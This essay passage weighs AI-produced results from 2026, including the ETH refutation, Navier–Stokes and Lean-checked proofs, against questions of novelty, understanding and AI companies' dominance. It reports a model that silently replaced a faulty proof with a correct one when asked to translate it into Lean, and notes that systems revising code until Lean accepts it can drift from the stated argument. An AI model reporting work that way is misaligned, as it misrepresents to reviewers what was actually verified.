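3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches, each either on or off, can be set to obey every rule on a list. No rule involves more than three switches. A typical rule requires at least one of three things to be true, for example that switch 4 is on, that switch 7 is off or that switch 9 is on. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps, and computer scientists knew methods that take about 1.3ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that even with the best possible method, each added switch multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1.

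Hundreds of papers relied on this to argue that other problems are hard. Not every expert believed it. Ryan Williams of MIT told the news agency AFP, in an interview that appeared as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he felt vindicated when it fell. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the algorithms with which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it:

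2^O(n log log n/√log n).

The exponent is n divided by something that grows without limit, so the cost of an extra switch eventually falls below any fixed factor.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains in plain terms the main idea of one of the two algorithms in OpenAI's paper. The algorithm counts the switch settings that obey all the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Counting would be much easier if 100 switches could be split into two groups of 50, with no rule involving switches from both. One could then count the good settings for each group and multiply the two counts, which would mean trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In hard problems, the rules connect all the switches, so they can't be split this way.

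The algorithm therefore replaces the problem with a family of related ones, controlled by a number T. When T is 0, the problem is the original. At certain other values, it nearly splits into teams, and the count is easier to calculate. The count is a polynomial in T, so enough information from those easier values determines the count at T = 0.

Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, the settings can't be counted separately for each rule. Dias and Lima then replace switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. When T is 1, this rule involves only switch 3, which must be on. Switches 1 and 2 then have three allowed settings and switch 3 has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. For any T, the count is 5 − 2T, a straight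 line with a slope of −2. Following this line back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count for the original rules.

In larger problems, finding the slopes and the rates at which they change takes the most computation. Hard problems also can't be split perfectly, so the algorithm summarizes each team, for example by how many of its switches are on, and works through all possible values of those summaries. Most of the proof is about keeping the computation for both steps low at the same time. Recovering a count from a polynomial is an old technique, as are several of the other parts, but combining them gave a result that most specialists had thought impossible.

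Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites the conditions linking groups of switches as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which it can calculate quickly in an order suited to that term. It then merges groups and repeats the process. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, written with Claude, tested whether this was an older technique in another form. With four groups, and N possible values for each link between two groups, the two older kinds of method need at least N⁴ steps. The new one needs about N^3.83 if matrix multiplication can be as fast as many experts suspect, and about N^3.93 at the best speeds reported in recent preprints. This is good evidence that the method is new, as well as the result.

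Neither algorithm has any practical use. For problems with a few rules per switch, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's sharpest proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. For problems with one rule per switch, Anthropic's algorithm was at first guaranteed to beat the best older algorithms only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. Majdoddin lowered that threshold to 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

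Brunner and colleagues show that many results that depended on the refuted hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The weaker hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) and is consistent with both new algorithms. The AI systems supplied the refutation and its methods, but humans had proposed the replacement hypothesis 36 years earlier.

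OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October 2026, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm the same day, without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Impagliazzo told reporters the coincidence was a complete shock, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

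Both companies published on 26 October. Three outside scientists had spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described at the time. The dates matter more to the dominance argument than the mathematics does, because they show that neither company could have gained an exclusive advantage by keeping the discovery secret. Its main competitor had made it too.

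### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest network that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Any algorithm for finding it has to look at every price, so the best possible running time is proportional to the number of links. In the 1990s computer scientists achieved this with an algorithm that makes random choices, but nobody could do it without randomness.

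Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm on 23 November 2026. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", meaning GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. An algorithm is a way of reaching answers, so a new algorithm is by definition a new method. The researchers' statement is better evidence of where the ideas came from than a company's announcement would be, because researchers usually gain by claiming credit and these three credited the AI.

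### Four more famous problems

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that move points using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is undone by the one that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture says that if such a map changes the volume of every small region by the same nonzero factor, another map of the same kind will undo it. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), by a specialist in quantum computing, mentions the conjecture's disproof in passing among the AI results before August 2026. The disproof is a new result, but the way the counterexample was found counts as a new method only if it can be used on other problems.

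The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with some tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said it had started work only a week earlier, with a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

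This result is clearly new, but it is harder to say who had the method first. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced his work with Levent Alpöge. In mid-August, the two had shown, also using language models, that related equations break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Rumours spread that OpenAI's proof drew on unpublished work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says the company denied all the allegations.

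On the same day that it announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists have used for decades, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. A committee that included the physicist David Gross accepted the proof in November. The result is new, but part of the method comes from earlier human work, which the committee found OpenAI had not properly credited.

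The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of these problems. An unreleased model proved it in November 2026. As with the unit distance problem, the problem's fame doesn't show how new its solution is. Only a few weeks have passed since the proof, which is too little time to see whether specialists can use its ideas on other questions.

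| Case | Highest level of novelty | What people had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | None | The solutions |
| Unit distance problem, May 2026 | New method | Nearly all the parts |
| Jacobian conjecture, by August 2026 | At least a new result | The question |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | At least a new result | Related results; the origin of the method is disputed |
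| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | New method | Several older techniques |
| Yang–Mills theory, October 2026 | At least a new result | Earlier work on which the proof rests |
| Minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | New method | Checking and simplification |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | At least a new result | The question |

A new method counts as new understanding under the definition used here, so the strict claim that AI systems only rearrange what people knew is false. None of the cases clearly produced a new concept. This is weaker evidence that AI systems can't produce one than it seems, because people had already posed the question in each case, which left little need for a new way of posing it. Mathematicians also took decades to accept Cantor's ideas, so one of these proofs could already contain a useful concept that nobody has recognized yet.

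### Fields without a proof checker

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world. A preprint on quantum gravity that Chandrasekaran wrote with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 drew both praise and criticism, and no program can settle which is right. Experiments can't settle it soon either, because the effects of quantum gravity are far too weak for existing instruments to detect. Deutsch accepted a test from Altman in which a model works out a theory of quantum gravity, but for the same reasons physicists might argue for years over whether the model had passed.

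In early 2025 José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents built on the company's Gemini model, a question they had already answered through experiments but not yet published. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside shells like those of viruses, and the researchers asked how the same pieces had got into very different species. After two days, the system's top suggestion was the answer the team had found, that the pieces attach themselves to the tails of many different viruses. A virus's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, so a piece of DNA that can use many kinds of tail can reach many species.

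The system had a large hint, because it had access to a 2023 paper in which the same team showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. It still had to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses than the researchers had first assumed. Penadés later said that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. The system therefore produced its explanation by recombining published findings. The explanation was not new understanding in the strict sense, because the laboratory already had it, but a system that can do this for a question researchers have already answered can probably do it for some open questions.

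Discoveries of this kind would take longer to turn into power than a new algorithm would. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of GPT-5's scientific uses that even the right idea can take years to become a product or treatment. The Imperial team had needed years of experiments to reach and confirm its answer, and in two days the system did only the reasoning part of that work.

### What a list of successes leaves out

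In late July or early August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. If it tried 20 in all, the model solves half of such problems. If it tried 2,000, the model solves one in 200, and the real cost of each solution was up to $400,000. Wood similarly complains that the announcement about the unit distance problem does not include how many times a model's claimed proof was wrong.

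The results also depend on how the problems are chosen. Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This method finds the problems that happen to suit the system. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so he expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. The results so far are therefore better evidence of how many such problems there are than of how well a model would do on a particular problem chosen in advance.

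Unreported failures make AI systems look better than they are, but companies can also withhold or delay reports of successes, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October 2026, and it had its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for ten days before telling the public. In the AFP interview carried by The Standard, Paturi said that publishing a proof does not give everyone equal access to the tools behind it. A solution to a famous problem is good advertising and gives its owner little power over anyone, so a company has a strong reason to announce it. It would have more reason to keep quiet about a better way to train models or break into computers. The public record is therefore least likely to include the discoveries that matter most to the dominance argument.

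The amount of human help also varies, and outsiders can rarely measure it. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt, while Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with several models for most of a year. Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and Willison quotes a prompt that told the model "again" not to look for low-hanging fruit. By Gowers's measure, even brief advice can be a lot of help. Mathematicians might have found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture if somebody had told them ten years ago to look for one and they had believed the advice.

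Complete records of prompts and failed attempts would make it much easier to judge how much humans contributed. According to Enter.co, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams asked OpenAI for all the raw data behind its refutation before they began their independent review, and the company agreed to publish it.

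## Whether solving a problem amounts to understanding it

Even a complete record of how a model found a proof would not establish whether the model understands the proof or whether people can learn anything from it.

A proof can settle a question and still teach people little. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that fifth-degree equations, unlike quadratics, have no general solution formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

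### Testing a system for understanding

Many philosophers treat understanding as a set of abilities. James Woodward argues that a good explanation lets people say what would have happened if conditions had been different. Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why a claim is true can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

Galois's theory gives people these abilities. They can use it to answer new questions, such as which fifth-degree equations can be solved by taking roots (x⁵ − 2 = 0 can, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't). It also shows why Abel's result applies only from degree five up. The symmetries among four or fewer solutions always break down into simple steps that correspond to taking roots.

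John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could pass any such test without understanding anything, because it only manipulates symbols. He may be right about conscious understanding, but the dominance argument depends on what an agent can do.

The First Proof project tests whether models can answer new questions, using research problems that the contributing mathematicians have solved but never posted online. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes the second batch, in which experts refereed answers from four AI systems for correctness and exposition. The systems used models that were public in late May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer needed at most minor revisions. Each system may have passed fewer than seven, but the result is good evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems and often explain the solution acceptably.

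There is weaker evidence that models can identify where their results stop holding. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after it released them, according to The Indian Express. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had invalidated. Only about 42 per cent of the main results in the remaining papers had machine-checked proofs, so there may be more such mistakes.

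In January 2026, Exame (2026) reported that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in the New York Times that AI seemed like a clever student who had memorized everything for the exam but lacked a deep understanding of the subject. By October he was describing AI as much more capable, writing in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), the slides for a Caltech lecture, that frontier models can solve many open problems that people had thought difficult, increasingly often without any expertise from the user. Nobody can solve an open problem by memorizing answers, although someone who had memorized every known method might solve many of them. Tao still called AI's abilities extremely "jagged", with poor performance where judgement is subjective or data is scarce.

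Other mathematicians give the systems more credit. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas" and don't merely carry out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's papers but calls the writing atrocious. Tao similarly complains in his essay that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly.

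By Hills's standard, models do better at reaching new conclusions than at explaining them. Their poor explanations are only weak evidence that they lack understanding, because developers have mostly rewarded them for correct proofs, and a proof can be correct without being readable.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians studied, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. The medallists fear that companies will produce answers too fast for anyone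 to do this work.

Tao's essay uses Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, to explain the problem. Before a result benefits the field, it has to be proved, verified, written up clearly, absorbed by other mathematicians, and finally fitted into the standard theory. When proofs were scarce, counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress through all these stages. AI has greatly accelerated proof and verification, so the count can now rise while the later stages fall behind. Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give an expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can explain to be incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

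The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that mathematicians have different aims. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly to solve problems.

His own story shows that people who are given an answer can miss the understanding they would have gained by trying the problem themselves. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to another cube. He looked at the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then at the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which rise by 6 each time. He never found a proof, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

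In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends using results that nobody fully understands. He writes that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He is right that a theorem can be useful without being widely understood. But people wrote the classification, and each author could explain their own part, whereas a proof by an AI system may start out with nobody who can explain any of it.

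Many of the people in this dispute have something to gain or lose. The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, asked whether the mathematicians were "talking their own book", meaning arguing for their own interests. Their prestige has rested on solving hard problems, and M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, points out that their institutions spent decades rewarding output. Nguyen works for an AI developer. Gowers says that OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him. Martin Hairer signed the declaration and then joined an advisory group that OpenAI set up.

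The most credible testimony goes against the speaker's interest. The medallists had no professional reason to exaggerate AI's ability to solve major problems. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, said people may soon outsource thinking but cannot outsource understanding. Outsiders needn't defer to the medallists' opinion of what mathematics is for, because it is a value judgement. The medallists' reports that a proof is unreadable are harder to discount, because specialists are the people most likely to be able to read it. Anyone can also check those reports later by seeing whether specialists have begun to give talks on the proof and extend it.

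### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Two weeks after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians accepted that it was correct but had learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard says it is very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the 166-page paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

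They trusted the result because OpenAI had also published a version written as code for the proof checker Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated in the code, unless Lean has a bug. Someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Lean also doesn't check a separate proof written in English.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof of this claim into Lean. The proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The model instead produced a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

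They found mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control the solution's first m derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change and so on), the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs m + 5, so Lean confirmed a weaker statement than the one in the paper. Both versions add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole-number frequencies. The number of pairs of size about k grows in proportion to k, so the total is finite if the terms shrink like 1/k³, as they do in the paper. The Lean version makes them shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires an extra derivative. In another step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean version uses a different argument and gets a different bound.

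When an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, the code can easily depart from the paper's reasoning, because the only test is whether the code proves the theorem. If the paper contains an error, the system even has an incentive to find another proof.

The researchers found the mismatch after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. The company said its models had possibly produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether the paper's own argument is right. The theorem is therefore secure, but people who study the paper to learn why it is true are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

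The episode is also relevant to whether models can tell where an argument falls short. GPT-6 Astra identified the weaker bound in under four minutes, but only after the researchers named the step and asked it to look for discrepancies.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than working out whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst cases and doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

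Even a faithful version may be useless for learning. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. No one could learn number theory by reading it. In this case people already had an explanation, because Claude was following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof.

### What people have learned from game programs

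Chess and Go players have had superhuman programs for longer than mathematicians have, and researchers have measured what the players learned from them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test, a search for new concepts in AlphaZero's chess. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two. To exclude ideas that people already used, they kept only patterns that fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between people.

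The four grandmasters who took part solved one set of positions before they studied AlphaZero's solutions and a new set afterwards. Their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each stage had only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest gain was a single extra position. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck. Still, it shows how people might learn an idea from a system that can't put it into words.

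*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the human move. The comparison required simulating 58 billion game patterns.

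The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody in the records had played in the same situation, and such novelty became associated with better play.

Some of this may be copying. A player who memorizes a program's favourite openings will score well when a similar program marks the moves, whether or not she knows why they work. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, though the timing makes other explanations less likely. The study does show that people quickly absorbed something useful from machines that far surpassed them. They had good conditions for learning, since from 2017 they could run strong open-source programs at home, try any alternative move and see at once how the program would respond.

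### Who benefits from what people cannot absorb

When people can understand what an AI system has found, its advantage soon spreads to them. Within days of seeing AI proofs, mathematicians simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and greatly improved the unit distance result.

If people can't understand an idea produced by an AI system, human rivals will struggle to improve it or adapt it to new circumstances, even after it is published. They can still use the finished result, as patients use medicines they don't understand. Meanwhile, whoever runs the system can have it produce the next result. This supports the dominance argument's third premise, that rivals cannot catch up in time, but mainly for rivals without a comparable system. Another company's AI might learn a great deal from a paper that no human can follow.

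A company can also run a system without understanding what it produces. OpenAI's answer about the two proofs suggests that the company hadn't known how its own published versions were related. If a system's plans were as hard to follow as its proofs, its owner would have to trust the plans or give up the advantage. The system, not the company, would then have the better world model, which is closer to what the dominance argument describes.

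Fitting a result into standard theory is the slowest stage in Tao's account and can take decades, while recent leads between AI companies have lasted months. A company could therefore profit from an idea before people understood it, even if they were capable of understanding it given more time.

People may also become less willing to share what they know. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Secrecy would deny AI companies some of those ideas, but it would also make it harder for mathematicians to learn from one another.
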